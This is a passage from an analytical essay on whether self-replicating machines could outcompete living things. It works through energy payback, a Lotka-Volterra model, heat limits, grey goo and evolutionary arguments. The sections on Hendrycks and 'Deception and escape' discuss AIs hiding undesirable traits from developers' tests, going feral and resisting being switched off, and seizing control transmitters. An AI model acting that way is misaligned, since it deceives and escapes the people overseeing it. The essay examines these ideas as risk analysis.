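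which is exponential growth with a doubling time of

ln 2 × E / P, or about 0.69 × E / P.

The ratio E / P is the energy payback time, the time a unit takes to supply as much energy as went into building it. A payback time of 4 years gives a doubling time of only about 2.8 years, because each new panel starts to supply power at once and helps to build the rest.

Real machines would double more slowly than this. With a payback time of 4 years, the doubling time is 3.3 years if one panel in 25 fails each year. If no panels fail but each new one starts working a year after the energy to make it is spent, the doubling time is 3.4 years. If instead half the power goes to running computers and vehicles, it is 5.5 years.

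Four years is pessimistic for today's panels, though it was close to the real figure for some panels a decade ago. Low-tech Magazine's *How Sustainable Is PV Solar Power?* (2015) reports payback times of 1.6 and 1.9 years for two kinds of silicon panel made and used in Spain, and almost double that for panels made in China. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* puts today's figure at about one year, which by the formula would allow a doubling every eight months. For a whole solar-powered electricity industry it gives 1.6 years, longer than for any other industry in its comparison, so electricity would limit the growth of the others.

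Most of a modern solar panel's mass keeps it working outdoors for decades, but a panel in an economy that doubles every few months only needs to last a year. Binder therefore sketches a system that uses a thin plastic film, which nobody yet makes at scale, with its own power lines and batteries. If it sent its power 1,000 kilometres, the system would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. After adding the energy and time needed to build the factories, he estimates a doubling time of between ten days and a month. Nobody has built such a system, and the estimate covers only energy. Binder acknowledges that robots and computer chips need longer supply chains and might limit growth more.

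### Panels and leaves

Drexler's artificial plants, with leaves no better than the solar cells of the 1980s, would already have been more efficient than real plants. A field of crops stores about 1% of the year's sunlight as plant matter. The Spanish panels in Low-tech Magazine's figures turned 13 to 14% of sunlight into electricity, and ordinary panels now exceed 20%. This comparison slightly overstates the panels' advantage, because plants produce stored fuel and building material, while electricity must be used at once or stored. Even if storage lost half the electricity, a 20% panel would still provide ten times as much energy as crops on the same area.

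Duckweed captures sunlight much less efficiently than a solar panel, but it doubles in a day or two because a leaf takes so little energy to build. Efficiency matters more for how large a population can eventually grow on a given area than for how fast it grows. Binder estimates that panels of his design covering all of the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts. All the plants and algae on Earth store energy in new growth at a rate of very roughly 130 terawatts, so machines could match that rate using about 2% of the land.

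A population that covers 2% of the land is less than six doublings from covering all of it. If it doubled every year, people would have less than six years to respond.

### A model of competition

Ecologists have a standard model for two populations that get in each other's way, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s. Let L be the amount of life and M the amount of machinery. On its own, each would grow until it reached a capacity, K_L for life and K_M for machines. Together they follow these equations:

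dL/dt = r_L × L × (1 − (L + a × M) / K_L)

dM/dt = r_M × M × (1 − (M + b × L) / K_M)

Here r_L and r_M are the growth rates of life and machines when resources are plentiful. a is the harm one unit of machinery does to life, relative to the harm one more unit of life would do by using up resources. b is the corresponding measure of the harm one unit of life does to machines.

Suppose the machines have filled the world to their capacity K_M and only a trace of life remains. Under the first equation, life grows back if a × K_M is less than K_L and shrinks further if a × K_M is greater than K_L. Similarly, a few machines in a world full of life will spread if b × K_L is less than K_M. So if a × K_M is greater than K_L and b × K_L is less than K_M, the machines eliminate life from any start that includes some machines, an outcome ecologists call competitive exclusion.

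With both capacities set at 100, the model gives these results:

| Harm to life (a) | Harm to machines (b) | Life in the end | Machines in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 56 | 89 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 12 | 98 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 or 100 | 100 or 0 |

The growth rates r_L and r_M don't appear in the conditions for exclusion. If a is 1.2 and b is 0.2, machines that take ten years to double will still eliminate a form of life that doubles in 20 minutes. If a is 0.5 instead, even machines that double every day will leave more than half of that life alive. Growth rates affect how long the competition takes. They can also affect which side wins in the last row of the table, where each side harms the other more than itself and an early lead can decide the outcome.

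The outcome in the other cases depends on how much the two sides' needs overlap and how numerous the machines become. Suppose a stays at 0.5, which allowed coexistence, but the machines find a source of energy that life cannot use, such as nuclear fuel, and their capacity rises from 100 to 200. Then a × K_M reaches 100, equal to K_L, and life dwindles to nothing. A source of energy that machines don't have to share can therefore make them more dangerous to life, if each machine still takes up land.

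The model treats life as one substance, although a solar farm badly harms the grass beneath it and doesn't affect a microbe three kilometres down. It mixes everything together in one place, with no islands or other refuges. It keeps the capacities and harms fixed, though living things would evolve and machines would improve. It also assumes that the machines grow whenever they can and that nobody decides otherwise. Premises 3 and 4 are about those matters, so the model can't settle them. The model is best used to ask how large *a* is for each kind of living thing.

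### Do machines and living things need the same things?

Machines and living things need mostly different materials. Living things consist mainly of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen, and also need phosphorus, whereas machines consist mainly of iron, aluminium, silicon and copper, which organisms use in small amounts or not at all. Based on Binder's table of materials, covering all land with his panels, cables and batteries would take about 164 billion tonnes of iron but only 22 billion tonnes of carbon, about 4% of the carbon in living things. Coal, oil and gas reserves hold far more carbon than the machines would need.

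Copper is scarcer. The same design would need 5.3 billion tonnes of it to cover all land, but known resources come to 1.5 billion. By Binder's table, copper would run out once panels covered a little over a quarter of the land, although he says it would begin to run short only once they covered most of it. Machines could switch to aluminium wiring, as on the Moon, so a copper shortage would slow them down but probably not stop them.

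Machines would also have little reason to burn living things for fuel. Burning all the organisms on Earth would yield about as much energy as solar panels covering all the land would supply in six weeks.

Machines and living things overlap much more in their need for land and sunlight, because a panel and a plant cannot both use the same ray of light. Binder's film would lie on the ground and block light, much like the plastic sheeting farmers use to kill weeds. Machines might still hardly affect living things at first, because deserts get more sun than most farmland and panels don't need rain. The Sahara is about 6% of the world's land, and at Binder's figure, panels there would supply around 360 terawatts, some eighteen times what humanity uses now.

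Kelly thought that new species mostly find new niches, while Moravec expected them to replace existing ones. Kelly is probably right about the early stages, when a machine population has the deserts to itself. But a population that covered the Sahara would need only about four more doublings to cover all of Earth's land. Unless something stopped its growth, it would fill the deserts and then need land that living things occupy.

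Humans would be in trouble well before that. Cropland covers about a tenth of the land, and much of it is flat, accessible and close to power lines and roads, which would suit machines too. Losing most of it would starve people while leaving the forests and oceans full of life, so a is large for humans. Moravec's argument about prices would make it larger still, because people could lose their food supply to a higher bidder before any panels were built on their fields.

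### Where the living mass is

In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that living things on Earth contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants contain 450 billion tonnes, bacteria about 70 billion, fungi 12 billion and animals 2 billion, including 0.06 billion in humans. Such totals are uncertain. For example, *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* uses an older figure of 60 billion tonnes for the mass of all animals, which is several times higher than the 2018 estimate even after allowing for the water in their bodies.

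Plants make up most of life by weight, so machines that covered the land could kill most of it by capturing the sunlight plants need. Most of the animals and fungi that depend on plants would die too. Marine algae would remain unless the machines also covered the sea.

Bacteria and their relatives the archaea would be much harder to remove. The census placed most of their mass deep underground, although later estimates have been lower. Many of these microbes live on buried organic matter, and some on hydrogen that forms when water reacts with rock, so they could survive for a very long time after plants died out. Some microbes can grow at 122 °C. Heating the top five kilometres of the Earth's crust by 100 °C would take all the power from a planet covered in Binder's panels for about 3,000 years, ignoring losses. If the surface stayed scorching hot, the heat would eventually spread that far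 down on its own, but this would take hundreds of thousands of years. I see little reason why any machine population would do this as a side effect of growth, so I'd treat the end of all DNA-based life as a much stronger claim than the end of forests or of people.

The mass of human-made things is a limited guide to how much they displace living things. Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated in 2020 that buildings, roads, machines and other products in use weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes, roughly the dry mass of all living things, and that the total had been doubling about every 20 years. Most of it is concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt, which take up little land for their weight. Over the past ten thousand years or so, people have roughly halved the mass of the world's plants, mainly by clearing forests for crops and livestock, so most of that loss came from one kind of DNA-based life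 replacing another.

A change in how quickly human-made mass doubles would matter more than its present total. If that mass doubled every year for ten years, it would grow about a thousandfold, enough to cover all land with three metres of concrete.

### Heat and air

Machines could also harm living things without competing with them for resources, because all the energy machines consume ends up as heat. Solar panels add fairly little heat, since the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight, though dark panels on bright desert sand absorb more. Nuclear power, fossil fuels and sunlight beamed down from space all add heat that would not otherwise have reached the surface.

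Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Using a hundred times as much would add 4 watts of heat per square metre, about the same as doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach that level in under seven years.

Davidson and Hadshar think that heat would limit the number of robots more than raw materials would, and warn that the Earth would become uninhabitable if machines produced significantly more energy than the planet receives from the sun. Much smaller amounts of heat would also be dangerous. Heat equal to the sunlight the Earth absorbs would raise its average temperature by nearly 50 °C, even without feedback from clouds or water vapour. Davidson and Hadshar also calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion robots, each using as much power as a human body.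 If the robots got that much energy from fusion instead, the extra heating would be about 20 watts per square metre, five times the effect of doubling carbon dioxide.

Machines could also do damage by changing the air. Fossil fuel reserves hold about a trillion tonnes of carbon, according to Binder's table. If machines burned it all within a few years, before the oceans could absorb much, atmospheric carbon dioxide would roughly double from its present level.

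Machines would be unlikely to use up the oxygen in the air unintentionally. If all the iron in Binder's planet-wide grid rusted, it would take up less than a hundredth of 1% of that oxygen, and burning all living things would use about a tenth of 1%. If photosynthesis stopped, animals would starve long before they suffocated. A machine population might deliberately remove oxygen because it corrodes metal, but that would be an enormous project.

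### Grey goo

Grey goo is the extreme case, in which the machines eat living things directly and the overlap is complete. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a microscopic replicator that copies itself every thousand seconds in a bottle of chemicals. After ten hours there would be 68 billion of them, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if the chemicals didn't run out long before then. As with Lane's bacteria, the calculation shows what unlimited exponential growth would do. The robotics researcher Robert Freitas worked out some of the limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), where "ecophagy" means the eating of ecosystems.

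Travel is one of them, because once replicators have used up everything around them, only those at the edge can keep multiplying, and the population grows no faster than the edge advances. A cloud carried on a steady wind of 10 metres per second would take more than three weeks to reach the far side of the world. Drexler's "matter of days" would therefore require releases in many places or much faster winds.

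Heat is another limit. Freitas assumed that turning a kilogram of living matter into replicators takes about 100 megajoules. He found that converting all living matter slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would take some 20 months. Faster conversion would cause more warming and be easier to notice. A rough check supports his result, since converting all living matter, without its water, in 20 months would release about 4 watts per square metre, the same as in the example of a hundredfold rise in human energy use. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* estimates that a quarter of all biomass would be converted within a few weeks. If that took four weeks, the heating would be much greater, at above 20 watts per square metre using Freitas's energy figure.

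Replicators would also need energy to convert biomass into copies of themselves. Burning dry plant matter yields only about 20 megajoules per kilogram, a fifth of what Freitas thought the conversion would require. Replicators with no other source of power would have to burn five kilograms for each kilogram they converted, so only about a sixth of the biomass could become replicators. The other five sixths would be burned as fuel. Replicators that ran on sunlight would face the same energy limit as solar panels.

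Chemists have disputed whether such machines could exist. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that a machine could not build things atom by atom with tiny mechanical fingers. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit where the reaction happens and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his designs would guide reactive molecules into place, and that enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and asked how Drexler's machines would work without it. Drexler said they would work more like a factory than a cell. The two never agreed.

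I find Smalley's objection stronger against Drexler's dry, diamond-hard machinery than against grey goo in general, because bacteria are microscopic replicators that eat living matter, and they do it in water. But bacteria have not eaten the biosphere in more than three billion years, because other organisms resist them and food runs short. Drexler's side can reply that evolution moves only by small steps, each of which has to work, so better replicators might exist that could never evolve. This is possible, but nobody has shown that such a design exists, and a watery replicator built on the same principles as a cell would probably share many of a cell's weaknesses.

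Drexler later played down the danger of an accident and said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't require any machine that can live and multiply in the wild. A factory with fixed parts and delivered materials would be simpler and more efficient, and it would have low closure. Their argument makes an accidental release from a laboratory less plausible, since the laboratory would have no reason to make such a replicator, but it doesn't rule out someone building one on purpose.

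## Whether evolution would favour machines that displace life

Drexler and Phoenix point out that a sensible manufacturer has no reason to build a replicator able to live in the wild. The same is true of larger machines, so something has to push them to spread. In Premise 3, that could be selection or economic pressure. These can produce very different results, because people choose which machines to build and buy, while nobody chooses which wild animals breed. Writers since Butler have often treated the two processes as one.

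### The conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard test for natural selection in 1970. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, apply it to AI systems, but it works just as well for factories that copy themselves. It has three conditions:

- Variation: the members of a population differ in form or behaviour.
- Differences in reproduction: some kinds leave more copies than others.
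- Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect how many copies they leave.

Self-replicating machines would easily meet the condition that some variants reproduce faster than others. Where copper is scarce, for example, a factory that needs less of it will finish its next copy sooner.

In von Neumann's scheme, each machine inherits a copy of its parent's description, but not changes made only to its parent's body. If a factory replaces a worn conveyor with a better one but doesn't alter its description, its offspring will have the old kind. Freitas and Merkle quote the philosopher Robert Brandon's remark that self-repairing replicators might not pass on changes in their structure, and they think the distinction could be useful for mechanical replicators.

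Natural selection may need even less than Lewontin's conditions. *From Survivors to Replicators* uses simple computer models to argue that it can occur among things that neither reproduce nor inherit anything. In a fleet of robots that can't copy themselves, for instance, the durable ones would make up a larger share as the others broke down. That might make the fleet sturdier, but it wouldn't make it grow, so premise 3 still requires machines that copy themselves.

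Variation is the condition that self-replicating machines might fail.

### Copying without errors

Living things vary partly because they copy their DNA imperfectly. Boudry and Friederich give an error rate of about one letter in 100,000 for basic copying, and quote a rate of at most one in ten billion after proofreading and repair. At that lower rate, a copy of the 272-billion-bit description of NASA's lunar factory would contain up to 27 errors.

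Computers can do far better. A designer can calculate a short number, called a checksum, from the whole description and store it in every machine. Before a machine builds anything, it recalculates the checksum from its own copy of the description and stops if the two numbers differ. With a good 256-bit checksum, a randomly damaged description has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of passing.

A broken checker in one machine would make little difference. The machine might give its offspring a damaged description, but it would have built the offspring, including a working checker, from its own undamaged description. The offspring would find the damage and stop. For the error to spread, the checkers would have to keep failing generation after generation, or the damage would have to disable the checker specified in the description.

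A designer who wants a standard-replicator, which makes faithful copies, can probably build one. Most developers of maker-replicators would not want their machines to evolve, and Taylor and Dorin observe that work on evo-replicators takes place mostly in software. If that pattern holds, the machines best able to take land and metal will be the ones whose designers least want them to evolve. Microscopic replicators that stored descriptions of themselves in molecules, as cells do, might be harder to protect from mutation.

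Errors that did get through would mostly break the machine. In an early paper on artificial organisms, the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin noted that computer viruses copy themselves freely but don't evolve naturally, because a random change to the program almost always ruins it (*Artificial Life*, 1990). The viruses of the time did form family trees, but human programmers had made the changes.

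Farmer and Belin also described VENUS, a simulation in which small programs mutated and competed for a computer's memory. Each region of memory received resources at a steady rate, and a program needed enough of them to run. Simple programs that copied themselves arose spontaneously, but they never became much more complex. Ray's Tierra programs soon evolved further, but only inside a computer that Ray had set up for them to evolve in, whereas the designers of a self-replicating factory are not trying to make it evolve.

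### Redesign and rivalry

Error correction doesn't rule out variation, because people can change a design on purpose. Farmer and Belin compared this to the theory of the French naturalist Lamarck, who thought that animals passed on traits they acquired during their lives, so a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring. Giraffes don't evolve this way, but human culture does, because people can teach what they have learned.

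In Farmer and Belin's account, machines would inherit improvements in two stages. At first, people would edit the machines' descriptions for commercial reasons, much as they now revise car blueprints. Later, machines intelligent enough to understand their own descriptions could edit them. Every later copy would have the improvement, so evolution would not have to wait for a lucky accident. They expected this to speed up evolution about as much as the arrival of culture did.

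*The Next Evolution* adds that a parent machine could copy the state of its control system, after a lifetime of learning, straight into its offspring. Makers might have good reasons to allow this. The chapter argues that no designer can foresee every situation a machine will meet, so machines that can learn or evolve are easier to build than machines with a plan for everything. A designer could still let each machine learn but start every new copy from the original program. Each copy would then have to relearn the same lessons, and a competitor might decide to avoid this by letting copies inherit what their parents had learned.

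Competition between manufacturers can also supply variation, even if error correction keeps each company's machines identical. Suppose ten companies each release a different design. Each design passes unchanged to its copies, and some multiply faster than others, so the population as a whole meets Lewontin's conditions. Selection continues until one design has taken over, then stops for lack of variation until someone releases a new one.

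Boudry and Friederich note that companies borrow from each other, which mixes the lines of descent and makes natural selection a less accurate description. If every maker adopts the best battery within months, no design outcompetes the others because of it. But this would hardly protect a forest in the machines' way, since a feature that lets machines use more land could spread even faster through imitation than through reproduction.

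### How fast selection works

Even when machines meet all the conditions, selection can be very slow. Suppose a rare design grows by a fraction g₁ a year and the common design by g₂. The ratio of rare machines to common ones is then multiplied each year by (1 + g₁) / (1 + g₂). If the rare design starts at 1% of the total, the ratio is 1 to 99, and it has to increase 99-fold before the rare design makes up half. The time this takes in years is

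t = ln 99 / ln((1 + g₁) / (1 + g₂)).

For growth of 12% against 10%, the ratio rises by about 1.8% a year, and t is about 255 years.

| Growth of the common design per year | Growth of the rare design per year | Years for the rare design to go from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 255 |
| 10% | 20% | 53 |
| 100% | 300% | 7 |
| 0% | 12% | 41 |
| 0% | 100% | 7 |

The first row couldn't happen on Earth. If it started with 100 factories, at NASA's figure of 100 tonnes each, they would weigh about 700 trillion tonnes by the end, more than 600 times the weight of all human-made things now in use. The machines would run short of land or metal long before such a small difference in growth decided the outcome.

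A variant with a small advantage spreads faster when generations are short. With an advantage of 1.8% per generation, it takes about 255 generations to grow from 1% of a population to half. That is three and a half days for bacteria that divide every 20 minutes, and 255 years for factories that take a year to copy themselves.

A new variant that starts as a single machine also has to survive its first few generations. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that, in a large population of steady size, a variant's chance of surviving is roughly twice its advantage. With an advantage of 1.8%, about 96% of variants would die out by chance. A company that launches a new model with a thousand machines avoids most of this risk, which is another reason to expect redesign to matter more than copying errors.

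In all these cases, selection favours machines that multiply faster, so it favours harm to living things only if that harm helps machines multiply. Suppose 99% of machines can use only deserts, and the other 1% can also use farmland and forest. While there is empty desert, both kinds grow equally fast and their proportions stay the same. Once the deserts are full, the desert-only machines stop increasing. If the others keep growing at 12% a year, they make up half of all machines after 41 years, and if they double every year, it takes less than seven. So even if machines left forests alone for decades, that would be weak evidence that they would continue to do so.

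### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made the best-known recent case that evolution will turn machines against human interests. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. His paper is about AI systems in general, whether or not they have robot bodies. In Boudry and Friederich's restatement, the argument goes roughly as follows:

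1. There will be many AI systems, and they will differ from one another.
2. Some will be better than others at staying in use and spreading.
3. Later systems will keep some features of the successful ones. Together with the first two steps, this means that natural selection acts on AI.
4. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, for example between relatives or where both sides gain from exchanging favours, and AIs far more capable than humans would probably not be in those circumstances with us.
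5. Competition between companies and between countries pushes people to use the most effective AIs and to hand over more and more decisions to them. Hendrycks expects those AIs to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".
6. AIs can copy themselves and change far faster than humans can, so humans would lose a contest with them.

He concludes that humanity could lose control of its future, which is the mildest of the three grades of displacement, though he also warns of catastrophe. His argument applies to grasses and bacteria only if the AIs also control machines that can take the resources those organisms live on.

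*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI can be selfish in this sense without wanting anything, for example by helping people develop AIs that are more intelligent but harder for humans to interpret. But a robot that expanded only at the expense of wild animals would not count as selfish, so the argument leaves out much of what displacement could involve.

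Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that "natural selection" changes its meaning between steps 3 and 4. Lewontin's conditions can be met no matter who or what does the selecting, so they also cover dog breeding. The claim that selection produces selfish creatures is based on what happens in the wild, where nobody does the selecting. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting what AIs will be like.

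Dogs are their main example. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and have often killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. The dogs varied, they inherited their temperaments, and some left more offspring than others, but the result was the opposite of selfishness.

### Domesticated machines

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only half domesticated, since most choose their own mates. They argue that AI systems are still thoroughly domesticated, because developers decide which systems to train, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 through competition among language models in the wild.

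Competition between developers might weaken this control. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective AIs, even dangerous ones, for fear of falling behind. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer in competitive markets. Airlines that neglected safety lost passengers, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am. They admit that AI has many more uses than a nuclear reactor and that its developers understand it less well. But plant breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history, and their selection was not blind, even though some of their potatoes turned out to be poisonous.

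The aviation example applies less well to displacement than to product safety. A plane crash kills the airline's customers, so customers demand safe planes. If a company's robots covered a wetland, its customers might get cheaper goods while the harm fell on herons or on people in another country. Regulators could step in, as they did with reactors, but only if somebody with political influence cared about the losses.

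A larger problem with relying on domestication to protect living things is that obedient machines could still displace much of the remaining wildlife if their owners found it profitable. Cattle and sheep are docile, but they displaced wild mammals because people wanted meat, milk and wool and gave them the land. By Boudry and Friederich's own figure, humans and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Domesticating machines could therefore protect human control, and perhaps human survival, without protecting other DNA-based life.

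Domestication doesn't guarantee human safety either. An army could breed robots to be lethal, as people have bred some dogs to fight, and the robots would still count as domesticated. Farmer and Belin feared that once self-reproducing war machines existed, dismantling them might become impossible even if everyone agreed to try. They mention Stanislaw Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which two warring sides fill the space around their planet with satellites. As each side learns to jam the other's signals, both give their satellites more independence. They also make the satellites self-reproducing, because carrying material into space is difficult, and eventually neither side controls them.

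### Deception and escape

An AI that understood how people selected it might hide any traits they disliked. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would have reason to do so, but point out that this assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. For the explanation to be Darwinian, AIs would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers ever managing to select against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect that.

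This is a good reply to the claim that selection alone would make AIs selfish. It is less reassuring if selfishness first appears for some other reason, for example because power and resources are useful for almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich mention that argument but set it aside. Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and the same is true of developers who judge AIs by their behaviour in tests. If two systems behave equally well in every test, developers cannot use the tests to select the one that would also behave well afterwards.

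Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral" and copy themselves without human supervision. If these AIs varied and competed for computing power and money over many generations, selection could favour the ones that resisted being switched off. Boudry and Friederich borrow an illustration from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots in a walled jungle fight for control of a factory, and the winners use its 3D printers to make more robots like themselves. The AI Security Institute's tests of self-copying measure some of the skills an AI would need to go feral, but they don't show that any AI has done so.

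Machines that escaped human control might not evolve by blind selection. Boudry and Friederich expect highly intelligent AIs to plan their own development. This seems right for a single AI, or for several that can make binding agreements. Among independent rivals, however, selection would still favour those that planned to expand, because they would end up with more machines, however much foresight the others had. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has therefore argued that only a singleton, a single authority that can prevent challenges to itself, could reliably control evolution. Uploads could become similar rivals if people ran more copies of the most productive ones.

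Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where machines control their own reproduction, pass on useful changes and have independent rivals, and where people can no longer remove the dangerous ones. Boudry and Friederich's argument is strongest where people choose which machines are copied and can see the traits that matter. But if the people in charge want as many machines as possible, the economic half of premise 3 can be true even if Boudry and Friederich are right about selection.

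### Replacement or merger

Biologists have also asked whether humans and AI might evolve together instead of competing. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes how this could begin. Suppose people have AI devices that affect how many children they raise. When a child is born, the parents copy the algorithms from their own devices to the child's. Children then inherit the AI along with their genes, and selection can act on the combination of person and AI.

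*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) asks whether growing interdependence could turn humans and AI into a single unit of this kind. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's announcement of the paper, compares such a merger to the ancient fusion of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells. The version on idw, a German science news service, says that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy, and that societies, governments and institutions will affect the outcome more than the technology itself.

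Under this possibility, which is not a forecast, dependence would lead to merger without replacement. Rainey's later work, summarised in 2026 in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, sets out how to recognise such a merger. The combined human-AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and transmit their organisation in ways that let selection act on the combination as a whole. Even that might not produce a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a human-AI composite would need to count as one thinking individual.

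Today's AI mostly fails Rainey's test, because children get AI from the same few companies as everyone else rather than inheriting it from their parents. This could affect how AI treats people. Biologists generally expect a microbe that passes only from parent to offspring to evolve to do its host less harm, since it spreads only if the host has offspring. A microbe that can spread between unrelated hosts is under less pressure to limit that harm. By the same reasoning, an AI that spread only through families would succeed when those families did, whereas one that a company sells to everybody could spread without helping anyone have children.

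Selection on human-AI pairs would also be slow, because it could move no faster than people reproduce. If a generation lasts 25 years, a variety of AI that gave families a 1.8% advantage per generation would take more than 6,000 years to spread from 1% of families to half. Machines that doubled in number every year could fill the land within decades.

If a merger happened, DNA-based life would continue as one of the partners, though people might lose much of their independence. One of the two microbes in the ancient fusion became the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy. Mitochondria have lost most of their ancestors' genes and can no longer live on their own, but almost all still carry some DNA more than a billion years later.

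## What could stop machines from displacing life

Premise 4 is that nobody stops the machines. Anything that stops them must either work when premises 1 to 3 are all true or keep one of those premises from becoming true. Four things might do this: the design of the machines, law and property, a single authority able to restrain everyone, and the chance that the machines would find better places to go.

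### Limits built into the machines

Designers can try to keep premise 1 false by building machines that multiply only with outside help. In a broadcast architecture, the machines carry no full set of instructions and act on signals from a central computer. In a vitamin architecture, they depend on outside energy or on imports like NASA's "vitamin parts". Freitas and Merkle describe a microscopic system that combines the two. Tiny robotic arms on a pair of surfaces build more arms, doubling in number until they cover both surfaces. But lithography supplies the parts, and the power and control signals come from outside, so an arm that broke loose would be inert.

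These limits act at different speeds. Machines that need a signal for every movement stop as soon as the operator switches off the transmitter. Machines that only need a part they can't make themselves stop multiplying once the stockpile runs out, but those already in place keep working. If 4% of them failed each year, half would still be occupying their land 17 years later.

Phoenix and Drexler's fixed factories are safer still, because they contain no free-living replicators. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that fear of runaway machines had drawn attention away from more serious issues, including strategic competition. Built-in limits are also most likely to fail under strategic competition. A manufacturer of cheap goods has little reason to remove them, but an army would pay extra for machines that don't need a transmitter or a chip plant, because an enemy can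 jam one and bomb the other. Checksums wouldn't prevent the limits from being removed, because whoever edits a machine's description can calculate a new checksum. The satellites in Lem's *Fiasco* became independent for much the same reason.

Distance has a similar effect in peacetime. A radio signal from Earth takes about 10 to 35 minutes to reach the asteroid belt, so a mining robot there can't wait for permission before each move. Its owners would store its instructions on board and would want it to make its own spare parts, since a delivery could take years. Near Earth, a central transmitter has another weakness, because whoever seizes it, possibly an AI system, controls every machine at once.

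### Law and property

In a country with working courts, a company can't cover somebody's wheat field with solar panels unless it buys or rents the field. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) distinguishes two senses in which a population can be outcompeted. It can lose its resources to a more efficient rival and die out, which is called competitive exclusion. Or it can keep its resources, perhaps indefinitely, but hold a shrinking share of the total because the rival acquires so much more. Suppose people and machines each start with resources worth 100. If people keep all of theirs while the machines' holdings grow to 100,000, the human share falls from half to about 0.1%.

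Property law can limit displacement to this milder form only for people who own something. Moravec's argument about prices applies to everyone else, even if the courts work perfectly. The world has about 0.19 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels with 20% efficiency covering that area would produce about 70 kilowatts on average, worth about $6,000 a year at one cent per kilowatt-hour. If panels became so cheap that most of this money went to the landowner, a farmer who rented the plot to feed one person would have to charge that person about $6,000 a year just to cover the rent. Landowners would grow rich, and many other people would go hungry unless governments taxed the owners or the machines and shared the money.

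Wild plants and animals don't own the land they live on. They survive where governments protect it (about 17% of land today) or where no one has found a more profitable use for it. Growing demand for energy would put pressure on both kinds of land.

People without land might hope to earn a living by trading with the machines. The economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's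 hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

But Ricardo's result doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on, or that the stronger party gains more from trade than from taking the other's land. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which went to glue factories after cars arrived because their work no longer paid for their hay. He also mentions Native Americans, whose land could be worth more to Europeans than trade with them.

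Bostrom doubts that even owners would be safe for long. Powerful competitors could rob them openly or persuade governments to change the law in the competitors' favour. Resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space, would go to whoever expanded fastest. Some owners would also come to prefer growth to the life they had been protecting. And if a million people want that life to continue, each may leave the others to pay for it, as happens in conservation, where many people are glad that a rare frog exists but few donate to protect it.

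He does not think that a war over resources would necessarily wipe out the less efficient side. Unlike plants competing for light, intelligent agents can form alliances, and advanced ones might be able to prove that their commitment was permanent. Some of the less efficient agents could then join the winners before the war ended and be safe afterwards. They would need something to offer in return, which people might have but animals such as herons would not.

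### Bostrom's case for a single authority

Bostrom's paper mainly argues that a singleton may be the only lasting protection. He first questions the comforting view that evolution tends to produce better things. Life on Earth has a long record of growing complexity and intelligence, but any observers would find such a record in their past, however rare it was, because no observers arise on planets where life fails early. Even if progress was almost inevitable until now, it could still go wrong.

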